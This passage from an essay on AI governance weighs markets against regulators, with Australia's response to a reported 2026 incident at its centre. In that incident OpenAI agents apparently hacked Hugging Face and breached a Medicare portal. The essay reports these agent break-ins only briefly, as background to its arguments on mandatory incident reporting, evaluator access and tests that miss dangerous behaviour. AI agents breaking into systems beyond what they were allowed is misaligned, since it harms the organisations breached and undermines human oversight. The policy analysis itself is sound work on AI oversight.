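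Evaluators also depend on developers for access. After the breach, OpenAI asked METR and another independent research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covers the week of the attack in detail. The alarm of 27 June and the signs in May fall outside that week, and the public learned about them from OpenAI's own report. METR and Redwood are private, but a government institute without legal powers would face the same limit.

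Governments can require AI companies by law to report incidents. In November Australia announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that until then companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty.

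Officials have their own reasons to withhold information. The emails released in Canberra show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government published 18 recommendations from its review but not the full report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check.

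Politics also favours responding to disasters over preventing them. Leigh, himself a politician, says a government that prevents a disaster has nothing dramatic to show for it, while voters can easily see its response to a crisis. Voters also gain almost nothing from studying the risk, since one vote has so little influence.

One regulator can also impose the same mistake on everyone. Yang and Sandberg report that groups tend to perform worse when their members' judgements are highly correlated. Suppose an official test misses a dangerous behaviour 30% of the time. Three evaluators with independent methods of the same quality would all miss it only 2.7% of the time, but three who used the official test would still miss it 30%. Markets do not guarantee independence either. Before 2008, investors worldwide relied on the same few credit-rating agencies.

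Governments also fail the last of the five conditions. If officials impose a rule and the world carries on, they cannot prove whether the rule prevented extinction or was useless. If a regulator approved a system that caused extinction, nobody would survive to hold the regulator accountable.

### Comparing real institutions

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz warned against what he called the nirvana approach, which compares a real market with an ideal alternative and treats every difference as a reason for the government to act. He was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets would invest too little in research and invention. Demsetz thought it more useful to compare institutions that could really exist.

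This warning applies to anyone who concludes, only because markets cannot price extinction, that governments should oversee AI. In the Medicare case, the government did not notice a break-in to its own portal, checked its inbox once a day and took nine days to tell its AI Safety Institute. Defenders of markets make the same mistake in reverse if they compare that agency with the smooth adjustments of Hayek's tin market, because the real alternative in June 2026 was a company with unread records and no share price that outsiders could watch.

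Judging by these incidents, public bodies knew less than developers about what the models were doing, and usually found out later. But a government can learn more by passing a law that requires companies to open their records. Traders have no such power, and depend on someone who has seen the records being willing and able to trade.

### Putting disclosure to use

Mixed arrangements would use legal powers to obtain information and leave several independent groups to interpret it. Compulsory reporting is the obvious first step. Australia plans to combine it with independent evaluation of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But Infobae notes that the government's announcement set no deadlines and did not define a model that is out of control.

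A deadline would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours of finding the break-in, Services Australia would have received the email 27 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked at the records. A duty to report whatever a company finds may also discourage it from looking.

Suppose it costs a company $c$ to search its records, the search has a chance $q$ of finding an incident, and reporting one costs it $d$ in lost business. If it doesn't search, there is a chance $s$ that someone else discovers the incident. The company then loses $d$ anyway and pays a fine $F$ for having missed it. A company that cares only about money will search if the fine is above

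$$F = \frac{c + qd}{qs} - d$$

Suppose the search costs $1 million, $q$ is 30% and $d$ is $20 million. The fine has to be about $213 million if outsiders would discover one incident in ten, but $27 million is enough if they would discover half. Well-defended victims and outside evaluators therefore make a reporting law work better, even if they never see the company's records.

The reports could then supply markets with facts they now lack. Contracts on AI accidents need an agreed source for settlement, and a public register of incidents would provide one. It would also give insurers a record of past incidents from which to estimate rates. Suppose five developers reported a total of 40 serious break-ins over four years. If the underlying rate were constant, an underwriter could estimate it at between 1.4 and 2.7 per company per year, with 95% confidence. If there were no catastrophe in those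 twenty company-years, she could only put a company's annual chance of one at between zero and 14%.

She would still not know how many break-ins could have become catastrophes. Evaluators would have to investigate that, for example by giving the model more access in an isolated test and seeing how far it got. If insurers charged a developer very little while evaluators were alarmed, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. The insurers might have seen better security, or they might have ignored losses above their policy limits.

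Publishing incident reports in full would be dangerous, because they can contain methods of attack. Evaluators could see the full reports, while investors and insurers received counts and severity grades. It would be better for evaluators to assign the grades, since a developer whose share price falls after every serious incident has a reason to call its incidents minor. Evaluators should also disclose the limits of their access, including any weeks or models they did not examine. OpenAI said that METR and Redwood planned to publish the terms and scope of their work on the Hugging Face breach.

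Such a system would also need enough qualified people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan. Some of them may work outside both government and the AI companies. In October, international security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites down for repairs.

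Yang and Sandberg mention a proposal to reward accurate minority predictions, especially when the majority is wrong. A regulator could adapt it by paying a large bonus to anyone who demonstrates a dangerous behaviour that the official tests missed. This would give researchers a reason to look where others had not, and pay them while they could still use the money. But it would reward only the discovery of dangers that can be demonstrated safely, so nobody would earn a bonus for a dangerous model that behaved well in every test.
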